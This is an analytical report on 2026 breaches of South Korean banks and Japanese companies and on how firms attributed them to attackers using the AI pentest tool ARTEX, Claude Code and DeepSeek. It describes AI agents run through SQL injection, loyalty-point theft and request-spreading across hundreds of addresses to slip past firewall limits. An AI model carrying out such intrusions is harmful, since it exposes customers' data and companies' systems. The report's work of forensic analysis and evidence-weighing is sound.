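Even the prompts vary in value as evidence. The operator could have copied the document of standing instructions from somebody else's template, as people often do. Requests typed mid-session are less likely to have been copied, particularly if they respond to something the agent has just done. An attacker could also have used machine translation to lay a false trail, but someone who left the server's folders open seems unlikely to have taken such an elaborate precaution. Given these uncertainties, moderate confidence seems about right.

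The personal details came from a résumé request. According to Kim (2026), in *금융권 해킹범, 中 광둥성 거주 26세 男 추정*, the operator asked Claude Code after the attacks to write a résumé for a security researcher and include the results of the hacking. The details entered for it included an age of 26, studies at South China University of Technology in Guangzhou, and a location in Maoming. Both cities are in Guangdong province. The session also contained contact details.

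The details conflict. The operator first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19, but later gave the age as 26. A teenager might have added seven years to seem qualified for a job, in which case the degree could be invented too. Or a 26-year-old might have typed a false birth date out of caution and then forgotten about it. The person could also be fictional, or the résumé could have been for someone else. Maoming may be the most believable detail because it would impress an employer less than a degree would, but that is a guess, not a forensic finding.

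The server's location in Hong Kong does little to corroborate any of this, even though Hong Kong borders Guangdong. Hong Kong is a common place to rent servers, and Oasis Security's early search had found 39 addresses there with signs of ARTEX.

News reports soon made the identification sound firmer. On 8 October, Reuters' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) used "may". A day later, a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), described the suspect as "likely" a 26-year-old based in China. Kim's headline presumes that the culprit is a 26-year-old man living in Guangdong.

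CrowdStrike's findings partly support the word "likely". According to Coker, the firm thought the details in the session likely belonged to the person behind the ARTEX activity, but those details could still be false. Identifying the operator as a 26-year-old in China requires assuming that the operator was writing about themselves and gave their true age and home. CrowdStrike could not confirm the link, as Stanciuc reported, and BleepingComputer treated the details as too unreliable to establish anyone's identity.

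The contact details deserve particular care because they may belong to a real person. That person could be the operator, an acquaintance, or a stranger whose details the operator had borrowed. The police might be able to find out which from a messaging company's records. Members of the public cannot find out by searching for the name, and they may accuse someone who had no part in the attacks.

There may also have been more than one attacker. Lee reports that the police were considering both an individual and an organised group. CrowdStrike writes of a single "threat actor", but security firms use that term for groups as well as individuals. A résumé in one session would identify at most the person running that session.

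### Did the attacker want money?

Accounts of the attacker's motive appear to disagree. Coker reports that CrowdStrike assessed with moderate confidence that the attacker was financially motivated. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of BleepingComputer, the files showed that the attacker had no specific plan to make money from the stolen data.

Both accounts say the operator asked for help finding Telegram groups that traded in Korean data. This supports CrowdStrike's view of the motive, since someone who asks this wants to sell. But a thief with a buyer waiting, or with experience of this market, would not need to ask. The most reasonable reading is that the attacker hoped to profit from the data but had not worked out how. The two accounts are then compatible, since CrowdStrike's is about motive and the other is about how far the attacker had got.

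Neither account reports that the attacker found a buyer. Nobody has publicly connected the 1 billion won in Koo's later totals with the ARTEX server, so that money is not evidence of this attacker's motive either.

Listing the break-ins on a résumé for a security researcher suggests that the operator may have wanted recognition or a job as well as money from the data. This would be foolish if the employer recognised the banks, but less so if the operator intended to pass the attacks off as legitimate research. Moderate confidence in a financial motive is compatible with these other aims.

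These files contain no evidence of a state sponsor. A government that had ordered the theft would probably have told the operator where to deliver the data, so the operator would not have needed to look for buyers on Telegram. This argument is not conclusive, because hackers who work for governments sometimes also steal for themselves. Still, blaming the Chinese state for the Korean breaches would require evidence from another source.

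### The search for the operator

South Korea's National Office of Investigation announced a team of 28 investigators on 6 October. The next day, Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사 착수했지만*, reported that experts had warned the attacker would be hard to trace because the intrusions had passed through other countries.

CrowdStrike's findings gave investigators more leads than the addresses did. The company that rented out the Hong Kong server and the reseller of DeepSeek access may each have had a customer's name or payment details, which investigators could check against the contact details from the résumé. Getting those records depends on cooperation from companies, and perhaps authorities, outside South Korea, and any of the accounts could be in a false name.

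News coverage up to 5 November contains no report of an arrest over the Korean breaches or of CrowdStrike correcting what it had published about the operator. CrowdStrike's 29 October report on the espionage group VAPOR PANDA concerned a different user of ARTEX and did not change the status of the suspect in the Korean case. The person or group behind the bank attacks had still not been publicly identified.

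## The breaches at Japanese companies before the link was made

Japanese companies were reporting data leaks in the same weeks as the Korean banks, and their leaks were far larger. The victims included a securities house, a travel site and several restaurant chains. On 9 October 2026, the authorities in both countries were still investigating whether AI had played a part in many of the breaches, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026). Ten days later, GMO reported finding ARTEX on an attack server.

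### The companies and the numbers

Reuters named three well-known Japanese companies among those hit: Daiwa Securities, the telecoms company SoftBank Corp and the convenience-store chain Lawson. A week later, *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) gave figures for a longer list, and the highest were for companies that had received much less attention abroad.

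| Company | Date | What the attacker reached | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC Frontier (SoftBank subsidiary) | 7 October, company statement | Cloud system, disabled by ransomware | 495 clients lost services | Sim and Teo |
| SoftBank Corp | 9 October, press report | Not specified | Not specified | The Straits Times |
| Lawson | 9 October, press report | Not specified | Not specified | The Straits Times |
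| Daiwa Securities | 9 October, press report | Customer records, through the supplier Scala Communications | 220,000 records | The Straits Times, Sim and Teo |
| Citizen Watch | 16 October, press report | Customer records, through Scala Communications | 100,000 records | Sim and Teo |
| Arcadia | 16 October, press report | Supplier of disaster-alert systems | Nearly 800 client organisations | Sim and Teo |
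| Sourcenext (software) | 16 October, press report | Customer records | 22.51 million records | Sim and Teo |
| Skyticket (travel booking) | 16 October, press report | Customer records | 14.64 million records | Sim and Teo |
| Burger King | 16 October, press report | Customer records | 11.18 million records | Sim and Teo |
| Yakiniku King (restaurants) | 16 October, press report | Customer records | 10.78 million records | Sim and Teo |
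| Big Echo (karaoke) | 16 October, press report | Customer records | 8.72 million records | Sim and Teo |

Most of the dates in the table are when the articles were published, and the companies may have told their customers earlier. The table does not give the dates of the attacks.

The last five entries add up to almost 68 million records. The number of people affected is certainly lower, because the same person may have booked a flight through Skyticket and sung at Big Echo.

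Daiwa's 220,000 records leaked through Scala Communications, an IT supplier that also held data for Citizen Watch, so Daiwa's own network may have been secure. Reuters gives no details of what happened at Lawson or SoftBank Corp. The SoftBank entry in the table may refer to the attack on SoftBank's subsidiary IDC Frontier, in which case the table lists the same incident twice.

The IDC Frontier attack also differed from the rest because it used ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The frozen-food company Nissui had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners, and the websites of Ibaraki prefecture and its police headquarters went down. A ransomware attacker wants the victim to notice, while someone copying customer records to sell would rather go unnoticed for months. Some groups do both, but the timing of these incidents, which fell in the same weeks, is poor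 evidence that they had the same attacker. Other attackers were also active in Japan. According to a Straits Times headline, the police agency has counted 53 companies in Japan hit by a single ransomware group, Qilin.

### What the companies said about AI

The claims about AI in this coverage came mainly from people outside the affected companies. In the Reuters report, they come from security specialists, CrowdStrike and Google, and no Japanese victim says that AI broke into its systems. Sim and Teo's accounts of the incidents at Scala, IDC Frontier and Arcadia don't mention AI either. Harumichi Yuasa of Meiji University, cited in their article, thought the recent incidents appeared to involve advanced AI scanning for weaknesses. He saw no evidence of direct state involvement and thought the attackers wanted personal data to sell.

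An attacker may have used AI even if the company's breach notice doesn't mention it. Companies write these notices to tell customers what data leaked and what to do about it, often within days of discovering the breach. By then, a company may know that someone read its customer database but not what software the intruder used.

GMO named no ARTEX victims, so the table does not show which companies were attacked with the tool. In its 19 October post, GMO said only that eight of the companies it had identified as targets had announced leaks in September or October. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) points out that GMO didn't tie each leak to a particular attack server or say how much data was involved.

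Eight is also a small number compared with the 86 incidents that TrendAI, the security company Trend Micro's business for corporate customers, counted in Japan in September alone. GMO could see only part of the attackers' activity, so the true number may well be higher than eight. Still, a company that announced a leak that autumn was more likely to be outside GMO's list than on it. GMO's report is not enough to identify any company in the table as an ARTEX victim, even if its industry or the timing seems to fit.

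### Why many disclosures need not mean many attacks

Toshio Nawa, a visiting researcher at Japan's Institute of Information Security, warned early on that a run of announcements did not necessarily mean a run of attacks. Nawa's 6 October interview appears in Tabuchi (2026), *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* (roughly, "The real cause Japanese companies look away from when they blame AI for cyberattacks"). Nawa said that some announcements concerned older intrusions that investigations had only just uncovered. Others were updates from companies that had found more damage than they first thought, and sometimes several companies were reporting the same breach at a shared supplier.

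When breaches are discovered late, attacks that happened months apart can look like a single wave. Suppose intruders copy data from three retailers in March, June and September. In September, the first retailer finds its data for sale, the second notices something odd in a routine check of its logs, and an alarm alerts the third. All three disclose their breaches in the same week, and newspapers report a wave of attacks in September, although only one happened then.

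News of breaches can lead companies to discover earlier ones. On 8 October JPCERT/CC, the Japanese incident-response centre, published a page describing the attack methods behind the recent leaks, the traces they leave and the countermeasures, according to INTERNET Watch's *JPCERT/CC、相次ぐ不正アクセス事案について攻撃手法や対策をまとめたページを公開* (2026). The technology company Macnica published internet addresses for companies to look for in their logs. A company that followed this advice might find an intrusion from the spring and announce it in October, and it would then look like a new attack in the monthly figures.

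Shared suppliers probably had the largest effect. One compromise at Scala affected both Daiwa and Citizen. The intrusion at Arcadia affected nearly 800 organisations, at least 111 of them municipalities that relied on its disaster-alert systems. If every Arcadia client had published its own notice, there would have been more notices from that one intrusion than security incidents disclosed in Japan in all of 2025, which Trend Micro's *2025年の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2025) puts at 559.

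When companies raise their counts, the total number of records changes more than the number of incidents. A company may announce 50,000 affected customers and later revise that to 2 million, and a reader who sees both headlines can easily mistake them for two breaches. Such revisions continued after October. In early November, the site that published Nawa's interview ran a headline about a growing leak at the retailer Muji that might also affect its online store and credit card information.

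Trend Micro deals with some of these problems by counting a first notice and its follow-ups as one incident and leaving out cases known only from press reports. It also excludes lost documents, misdirected emails and other accidents. But it includes announcements by organisations affected by someone else's breach, so a breach at one supplier with many clients can still raise the total. It also adds incidents retroactively when companies disclose them late, and the figure for a given month can therefore change long afterwards.

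### Was there a real increase?

Some of the increase was probably real. Reuters reported that the 86 incidents in September were about 18% more than in August and 37% more than in July. That implies roughly 73 in August and 63 in July, against an average of about 47 a month in 2025. By early October the total for 2026 had passed 600, according to Sim and Teo, which was already more than in all of 2025.

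TrendAI's total for the first nine months of 2026 exceeded that for the whole of 2025. If the 2025 total was the 559 that Trend Micro published, at least 338 of the 2026 incidents occurred in the first half of the year, or about 56 a month. In that case, the increase over 2025 began well before 26 July, when ARTEX first appeared on GitHub. ARTEX may have contributed to the rise in August and September, but it can't explain the earlier increase.

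Specialists who work on such incidents also thought that something had changed. On 8 October, specialists from three security firms pooled what they knew in a post on Macnica's blog. They called the situation abnormal and said it was harder to deny that attackers were misusing AI than to accept it, as Inoue (2026) reported in *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」*. Their impression carries some weight because they see incidents that never become public, though it could also reflect more companies asking them for help.

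The number of breaches announced in September 2026 is a poor measure of how many attacks took place that month. If companies often take months to find an intrusion, some of the announcements may have been about earlier attacks, and some September attacks were still undiscovered when people counted the announcements.

As of 6 October, Nawa had not found sufficient basis for attributing the whole series of breaches to AI or to a coordinated campaign by one attacker. This was before CrowdStrike's report on the Korean banks and almost two weeks before GMO reported finding ARTEX. GMO's finding doesn't refute Nawa's assessment of the whole series, because it covered only some of the incidents.

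### 326 addresses in 40 minutes

The most detailed public description of the suspicious traffic came from another Japanese security firm, Cyber Security Cloud. For *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性* (9 October 2026), the firm searched its own observed traffic for the addresses that Macnica had published. It found what looked like a single attacker using 326 internet addresses to make more than 1,200 requests in about 40 minutes. The attacker did this several times.

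The attacker began with SQL injection, a decades-old technique. A vulnerable website passes whatever a visitor types into the login form straight to its database, so a visitor who types part of a database command may get the database to run it. This can let the visitor log in without a valid password. The attacker also checked whether the same weakness would expose stored information. Later, the attacker logged in with their own account and looked for ways to steal other users' loyalty points.

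The firm described the behaviour as "AI agent-like" because of this sequence. The attacker seemed to read each response before choosing the next step, and a simple script would be unlikely to move from the login page to loyalty points unless someone had programmed it to.

Spreading the requests over many addresses also helped them get past firewalls, which commonly block an address that sends too many requests in a short time. Divided evenly, 1,200 requests over 326 addresses come to fewer than four each, so a firewall that allows 60 requests a minute from any one address would not have blocked them. Together, the requests arrived at about 30 a minute, which is noticeable on a small website but not on a busy one.

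### GMO's first assessment: one post with two dates

A few days later, GMO published its own assessment, in which it judged from forensic logs that AI was probably responsible. The log analysis of 14 October and the advisory of 15 October mentioned in accounts of it are the same document. *日本企業狙う不正アクセスにAI 攻撃者が自律型侵入テスト「ARTEX」を悪用 GMOイエラエ調査* (Umebayashi, 2026) summarises a GMO post of 15 October and links to a web address that contains the date 14 October. In its 19 October post, GMO links to the same address and calls the page its "previous article". GMO may have prepared the page on the 14th and published it on the 15th. EconoTimes calls the advisory "separate", but may only have meant separate from the 19 October announcement.

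According to Umebayashi, the post described attackers who switched between hundreds of addresses to keep defensive equipment from blocking them. Cyber Security Cloud had described the same tactic, but that doesn't mean the two firms were watching the same attacker. EconoTimes notes that GMO's post didn't connect the rotating addresses to ARTEX. South Korean officials had tied at most 33 addresses to the bank attacks. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that the two countries faced the same operator.

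GMO's post also described attackers using AI to look for flaws in software versions that public warnings don't list. Suppose a warning says that versions 5 and 6 of a shop program have a dangerous flaw. A company that runs version 4 may conclude that it is safe, although perhaps nobody ever checked that version. A skilled person could read the older code to find out, but this takes time, and there are many old versions. A language model can do much of that reading quickly.

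Daiki Fukumori, head of GMO's cybercrime centre, considered it almost certain that the attackers had used AI, drawing on research into distinguishing human attacks from AI attacks in logs. In its post of 19 October, GMO described the earlier conclusion slightly more cautiously, as a high likelihood. Umebayashi doesn't say which features of the logs the research relies on, so outsiders can't easily judge how often the method would mistake a well-written script for an AI agent.

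Fukumori also thought that skilled attackers were behind the breaches. Fukumori saw easier attacks by amateurs as only part of the explanation, because the attackers had studied where companies' defences didn't match real attacks and had used AI to exploit the gaps. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike had described the Korean attacker as not very skilled. If both are right, the attacks in the two countries probably had different operators. But Fukumori and Meyers may have judged skill differently. A competent AI agent makes its operator look competent, at least to someone who sees only the victim's logs. Meyers had access to the operator's own files, which also showed the mistakes.

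### What else could leave the same traces?

Ordinary automation could explain much of what the firms saw. A short script can use commercial proxies as easily as an AI agent can, so the hundreds of IP addresses show that the attacker wanted to avoid being blocked but are almost no help in telling whether the attacker used AI.

The log of an ordinary vulnerability scanner can also look very much like reasoning. The free program sqlmap, which automated SQL injection long before language models could write code, tries one technique, then selects the next based on the database's response, using only rules that people wrote in advance.

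The turn to loyalty points is harder to explain with a general scanner, which isn't built to recognize points as something worth stealing. A human attacker could have run a scanner on the login page, given up, opened an account and looked around. One person could also average 30 requests a minute without any AI, using a script to spread them over many addresses. If the attacker adapted just as sensibly at dozens of companies at once, all through the night, a lone person would be much less likely, though a team working in shifts would still be possible.

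Stolen passwords could also explain some of the breaches. Motoki Nishio, another specialist interviewed for Tabuchi's article, said that login details for almost all of the affected companies had gone on sale shortly beforehand. A buyer with a working password doesn't need to find a flaw, and in the logs the intrusion looks like an employee or customer signing in. If one seller offered passwords for many Japanese companies at about the same time, several unconnected buyers could have caused a cluster of breaches. A buyer could have given the passwords to an AI agent, but the sale would explain the timing even if no AI was used.

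Most of the specialists who commented that week thought that attackers were using AI, but several acknowledged that they could prove little. An expert in ITmedia NEWS's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か* (2026) said on 8 October that nobody could tell from outside whether AI was involved in a particular incident, but that it would be unnatural to assume it wasn't. Hiroshi Kawaguchi, a security consultant, told Tabuchi's publication the next day that attackers had probably used some kind of AI to probe and attack many targets, but that there was no evidence. He put more blame on flaws that had existed for months or years. Masakatsu Morii, an emeritus professor at Kobe University, also rejected AI as the sole cause in INTERNET Watch's *「既知の脆弱性を対策すれば、AIが大きな脅威とは言いがたい」* (2026), published on 2 November. By then, GMO had found ARTEX on one of the attackers' own servers.

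## GMO's report of 19 October 2026: what it showed and what it inferred

Daiki Fukumori, the head of GMO's cybercrime centre, wrote the post of 19 October as a follow-up to the log analysis from a few days earlier. It consists of a few paragraphs, one image and a list of six servers. In it, GMO makes five factual claims and draws two larger conclusions, very little of which an outsider can check. The conclusions are that one group caused several of the Japanese breaches and that the attackers were using the same method as in South Korea.

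| Claim | What GMO published | What GMO left out |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX ran on infrastructure used to attack Japanese companies | A statement and an image without a caption | Server address, dates, version of ARTEX, backend model |
| The attacker targeted about 20 Japanese companies from it, nine of them in one industry | Two counts | Company names, the industry, how many attacks succeeded |
| Six more machines used AI and targeted mostly Japanese companies | A count and the main industries | Addresses, the AI tools, the number of targets |
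| Eight of the targeted companies had announced leaks in September or October | A count | Company names, which leak came from which server |
| GMO gave the information to law enforcement | A statement | Which agency, when, and what it received |

GMO also published no indicators of compromise, so other companies could not search their own logs for the same attackers.

### ARTEX on the attack server

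GMO investigated the infrastructure behind break-ins at Japanese companies and found ARTEX in use on it. GMO does not explain how it examined the infrastructure. An exposed control panel would have shown only that someone had installed the tool. But GMO could count the companies under attack, so it or one of its unnamed outside partners must have seen more, such as files on the server or records of its traffic.

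This is the best-supported claim in the post, although the text doesn't explain what the image directly below it shows, which machine the image comes from or when GMO captured it. Readers therefore have to rely on GMO for how the image relates to the attacks. GMO's account has some credibility because ARTEX is fairly easy to recognise from the server side and GMO gave its findings to investigators who could contradict it.

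GMO presents the discovery as support for its earlier judgement, based on victims' logs, that AI was probably behind the attacks. The discovery does support that judgement for attacks from this server. The post's title goes further and attributes many of the recent intrusions to AI, though the text connects the servers with only eight companies that announced leaks, a small share of the autumn's total. "Many" might refer to the cases GMO had investigated itself, but GMO doesn't say how many there were.

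### Twenty targets and six more servers

The attacker used the infrastructure with ARTEX on it to target about 20 Japanese companies, nine of which ran websites in the same industry. GMO doesn't name that industry. "Targeted" can mean anything from a quick scan to the theft of a whole customer database.

GMO refers to the place where it found ARTEX as "infrastructure", without giving a number of machines. Mimura (2026), in *GMOサイバーセキュリティ、国内企業へのサイバー攻撃攻撃で中国製AIペネトレーションツール「ARTEX」使用を確認*, took it to be one machine. This is the natural reading, because GMO counts the others as six more. Their main targets were:

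- Server 1: digital gifts, retail and distribution
- Server 2: education, gifts and printing
- Server 3: points and gifts, marketing
- Server 4: insurance and finance
- Server 5: e-commerce, media and logistics
- Server 6: e-commerce

GMO writes that these six used AI, but it reports only one ARTEX installation, on the infrastructure it examined first. The six could have run CyberStrikeAI, Claude Code or a program the attackers wrote themselves, and GMO doesn't explain how it recognised the AI.

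Gift companies appear in the lists for three of the six servers, but GMO draws no conclusion about motive. A thief can resell digital gift codes or loyalty points quickly, so the choice of targets fits someone who wanted money. It also fits traffic in which Cyber Security Cloud had seen an attacker looking for ways to steal other users' points. But gift companies also hold senders' and recipients' names and addresses, so the attackers may have wanted that data instead.

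The six servers are weaker support than they appear for GMO's view that the attackers ran campaigns limited to one country and a few industries. GMO used that view to guide its search, so finding six servers that fit it doesn't show how common such campaigns are. Testing the view would require knowing how many AI attack servers GMO came across that hit companies in many countries, and the post doesn't give that number.

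GMO found that the first server was used to target almost only Japan, but it limits this claim to what it can observe. That limit is important because GMO is a Japanese company and started from Japanese break-ins. The attackers may have deleted earlier target lists, or used another server for companies in Taiwan or Germany. At the end of the post, GMO says it was still investigating whether they had hit countries other than Japan and South Korea.

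### What eight disclosed leaks can show

Of the Japanese companies that GMO confirmed as targets, eight had announced leaks in September or October. GMO does not establish that the leaks came from these attacks. It mentions the eight after listing the six additional servers, so they probably come from the targets of all seven, and GMO doesn't give that total. Dividing eight by 20 therefore doesn't give the attackers' success rate.

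Coincidence would be a poor explanation for the overlap if the real figures were similar to these invented ones. If the seven servers targeted 100 companies, and 2% of comparable Japanese companies announced a leak in those two months, we would expect two of the 100 to have done so by chance. Eight or more would do so about once in a thousand times.

The case is weaker than this calculation suggests. GMO found the first server by investigating break-ins, so at least one victim, and perhaps several, was bound to be among the server's targets. The attackers may also have preferred companies with many customers and poor security, which are more likely to lose data to other attackers too. Even so, the attackers using these servers probably caused some of the eight leaks, though how many and which ones isn't public.

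### Did one group cause several of the breaches?

GMO writes that the eight leaks show a single attack group caused damage at several companies. This can mean that one group broke into at least two of the companies, or that one group ran all seven servers and was responsible for all eight leaks, which is much harder to establish.

The modest version of the claim is that one operator caused more than one of the breaches. If each of the eight companies was a target of at least one of the seven servers, at least two must have been targets of the same server. One operator would then have caused both breaches if both attacks succeeded, the announced leaks resulted from them, and only one group was using that server. GMO hasn't published evidence for any of these conditions, but together they are plausible.

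The larger version requires evidence that the seven servers belonged together. The similarities given in the post are the use of AI, the focus on Japanese companies and the concentration on particular industries. Unconnected attackers could easily share all of these in October 2026. AI attack tools were free, and according to Motoki Nishio, login details for Japanese companies had recently gone on sale, so unconnected buyers could have been using them. A criminal business could also have set up the servers and rented them to unconnected customers, which would make the machines look alike.

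An attacker with no particular interest in an industry could also end up targeting nine companies in it, because companies in the same business often use the same software or supplier. For example, an attacker who knows a flaw in a program for online gift shops and searches the internet for every site that runs it will get a list of gift shops.

The target lists could help decide between these explanations. If they were parts of one longer list, with no company appearing twice, a single group had probably divided up the work, because unconnected attackers would be expected to hit some of the same companies. E-commerce and gifts each appear under more than one server, but without the companies' names, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether any company appears more than once.

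GMO may have better evidence that it did not publish, such as the same login key on several machines or one customer account that paid for them all. That would justify the word "show". On the published evidence, one group probably caused more than one of the breaches, but it is only possible that a single group was behind all seven servers.

Four days later another Japanese company, Trend Micro, looked at the same wave of leaks. Its *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) covers three sets of attack infrastructure aimed at Japan. GMO published no addresses, so readers can't check whether any of the three are among the seven that GMO found.

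Fukumori's centre has named attackers when it had suitable evidence. On 5 October it published GMO's *日本の研究者を狙うサイバー攻撃 APT23関与の痕跡、学問への越境圧力に懸念* (2026), about attacks on Japanese professors who study China's internal affairs. There it named APT23, a hacking group with alleged ties to the Chinese government. It had found traces on a victim's device that suggested the group's involvement, and it described the attack from a fake journalist's interview request to the theft of the professor's access token. Two weeks later, it named neither a group nor a government in the ARTEX case. The simplest explanation is that it had no comparable evidence, though it may have been holding something back for the police.

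### Was Japan attacked by the same method as South Korea?

GMO words the Korean connection more cautiously than its claim of a single group. It writes that one can infer that attackers are now using the method CrowdStrike reported at the Korean banks against Japanese companies, because ARTEX appeared in both cases. GMO also sees a pattern across its own findings and CrowdStrike's, in which each campaign targets one country and industry and uses its own attack machine.

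The inference is sound if "the same method" means using ARTEX against a selected group of companies in one country, but many attackers would fit that description. A closer match would need the same way in, the same arrangement of agents and perhaps the same backend model. Umebayashi noticed that GMO had not named the models used in Japan, whereas CrowdStrike had identified DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as the main one in the Korean case.

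CrowdStrike reported on 29 October that the espionage group VAPOR PANDA had also used ARTEX with DeepSeek, along with another commercial model. The combination of ARTEX and DeepSeek was cheap and popular, so finding it in the Japanese breaches would not point to the attacker who targeted the South Korean banks in particular.

The choice of victims doesn't settle whether the same attacker was responsible either. In South Korea, the attacker targeted banks and other financial companies. In Japan, only one of the six additional servers was aimed mainly at insurance and finance. GMO can explain the difference if the attackers choose a new industry for each campaign, but it could also be explained by two attackers with different interests.

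GMO's idea that the attacker used a new machine for each campaign has a similar problem. It explains why one group might attack Korea and Japan from different servers, but two unrelated groups would also use different servers, so the lack of overlap is not evidence of a single group.

GMO may not have meant to claim a shared attacker. Its Japanese sentence about separate machines has no grammatical subject, which is normal in Japanese, and the language doesn't usually distinguish "the attacker" from "attackers". Umebayashi added a subject in brackets when quoting it. The sentence could describe one attacker who moves from country to country or attackers in general who work this way. An English translator has to choose between these readings, and someone writing an article in English can make the stronger claim without noticing.

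GMO doesn't give dates for the activity on its servers. Companies that announced leaks in September had lost the data by then. If these servers were responsible, the Japanese attacks began before the Korean campaign or at about the same time, not after it ended. One group could have run both campaigns at once, particularly with AI agents doing much of the work.

Neither GMO nor CrowdStrike appears to have published a comparison of the Japanese and Korean servers by early December. The materials for one probably exist, since CrowdStrike had the Korean operator's configuration files and the document of standing instructions for Claude Code. Finding a copy of that document on a Japanese server, with the operator's own additions, would be strong evidence of a connection, as would finding the same account with the reseller that provided access to DeepSeek. The police in the two countries could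 compare such details privately, and outsiders might learn the result only if there is an arrest.

### How much does finding the same tool prove?

A shared tool's value as evidence depends mainly on how many other attackers use it. The following example illustrates this with entirely invented figures.

Investigators know that the Korean attacker used ARTEX. They are about to examine a server behind a Japanese break-in, and they think there is a 10% chance that the Korean attacker ran it. If so, the chance of finding ARTEX on it is 80% rather than 100%, because attackers sometimes change tools. If somebody else ran it, the chance is the share of other attackers who use ARTEX.

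In a hypothetical set of 1,000 servers in this situation, the Korean attacker ran 100 and other people ran 900. ARTEX turns up on 80 of the Korean attacker's servers and, if only 2% of the other servers have it, on 18 of those. The Korean attacker therefore ran 80 of the 98 servers with ARTEX, so finding the tool raises the probability that the Korean attacker ran a given server from 10% to 82%.

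Now suppose that ARTEX has become popular and 40% of the other attackers use it. It is still on 80 of the Korean attacker's servers, but it is also on 360 of the rest. Of those 440 servers, 80 belong to the Korean attacker, so finding ARTEX on a server raises the probability that it is the Korean attacker's from 10% to 18%.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results:

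odds of the same operator after finding ARTEX = odds before × (chance of finding ARTEX if the operator is the same ÷ chance of finding it if the operator is different)

The fraction in brackets is 40 (80% ÷ 2%) when few attackers use the tool and 2 (80% ÷ 40%) when many do. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate.

| Probability before finding ARTEX (invented) | After, if 2% of other attackers use it | After, if 40% of other attackers use it |
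|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 2% |
| 10% | 82% | 18% |
| 30% | 94% | 46% |

A rare tool could reasonably almost convince someone who already suspected that the Korean attacker was active in Japan, but someone who thought this unlikely would still have doubts.

The number of servers examined also matters. Suppose investigators look at ten servers and tell the public only that they found ARTEX. Even if only 2% of other attackers use it, there is an 18% chance that at least one of ten unrelated servers will have it. If one of the ten did belong to the Korean attacker, the chance would be 83%. The fraction falls from 40 to about 4.6, so a starting estimate of 10% rises to only 34%. GMO doesn't say how many servers it examined before finding ARTEX.

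Nobody has published the share of attackers on Japanese websites who were using ARTEX in September and October, which is the figure that matters most in the real case. Counts of installations can't replace it, because they include the machines of researchers and honest testers. The higher count that Lake reported in November does suggest that GMO's discovery was better evidence of a common operator in mid-October than it would have been a month later. But according to the FBI, the tool already had several users in August.

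More similarities can strengthen the case only if they are independent of one another and reasonably rare. The concentration on one country adds little because GMO searched for servers with that feature. A private modification to ARTEX would be much stronger evidence. If only one attacker in 10,000 had it, finding it in both sets of attacks would outweigh almost any initial doubt.

### What GMO withheld, and its interest in the story

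GMO does not explicitly say why it left out names and addresses, only that it shared the information with law enforcement to prevent further damage. There are clear reasons for secrecy, though. Publishing a server's address would alert its operator that it had been found, and the operator could delete the files before the police copied them. Publication could also disrupt an attempt to monitor the server and warn the next victim.

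The companies also had good reasons to want to remain unnamed. The ARTEX server had targeted about 20 of them, and at most eight of those had announced a leak. The other dozen or so may have lost nothing, and naming them would have alarmed their customers needlessly. The attacker would also have learned from a public list which intrusions the defenders had noticed.

But secrecy hurts other firms. Earlier in October, Cyber Security Cloud had been able to trace an attacker's requests because Macnica had published internet addresses to look for. GMO's post gave other firms nothing comparable. Addresses go out of date quickly, which reduces both the benefit and the harm of publishing them. Once the police had secured the evidence or the attackers had abandoned the servers, GMO could have released the addresses with little risk. It could also have described how requests from the ARTEX server differed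 from ordinary traffic without revealing any addresses.

GMO has a commercial interest in the subject, because a wave of AI attacks on Japanese companies is good advertising for its security services. The page with the post invites readers to get in touch about security testing and advertises services including penetration testing, incident response and monitoring. In July the firm had announced its own AI platform, which combined advanced models with its hackers' expertise. Cloud Watch's *GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ、フロンティアAIとホワイトハッカーの知見を掛け合わせたセキュリティ特化AI基盤を構築* (2026) reported that the firm would use the platform to improve vulnerability checks, penetration testing and incident response, and that it planned a series of new services for the age of AI.

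This is a reason to be careful with the word "many" in the title and with the claim about a single group, since both make the danger look larger. It is a weaker reason to doubt that GMO found ARTEX. GMO had just given its evidence to the police, so inventing the discovery would have been reckless. CrowdStrike, which competes for similar work, had also already found the same tool in Korea.

### From a Chinese-made tool to a Chinese attack

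The text of GMO's post does not mention China. News reports added the accurate and useful detail that ARTEX was a Chinese-made tool, but several presented it in ways that encouraged readers to suspect a Chinese attacker.

EconoTimes stayed close to the source. Its headline attributed the claim to GMO and named the tool, but did not mention China or identify the attacker. EconoTimes also described the six further servers as using AI, but did not say they used ARTEX. Mimura's headline added "Chinese-made", but only to describe the tool.

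The Thai news agency InfoQuest went further in the headline of its 20 October 2026 article, which states as fact that attackers used an AI tool "linked to China" against several companies. The article's first sentence says only that this may have happened. The headline is too firm about China, while the article is, if anything, too cautious about the tool, since GMO had reported ARTEX as confirmed. "Linked to China" is also vaguer than "made in China" and could describe a program written by a Chinese engineer or one run by a Chinese government agency.

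InfoQuest also said the eight companies that had disclosed leaks were in retail, logistics and finance. GMO didn't publish their industries. Those three industries do appear in GMO's list of what the additional servers mainly targeted, so InfoQuest may have applied that list to the eight companies. Anyone using the article to guess the victims could easily pick the wrong companies.

eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) summarised the findings as "related attack servers". GMO inferred that the servers were related, but the summary presents this as something the investigators had identified.

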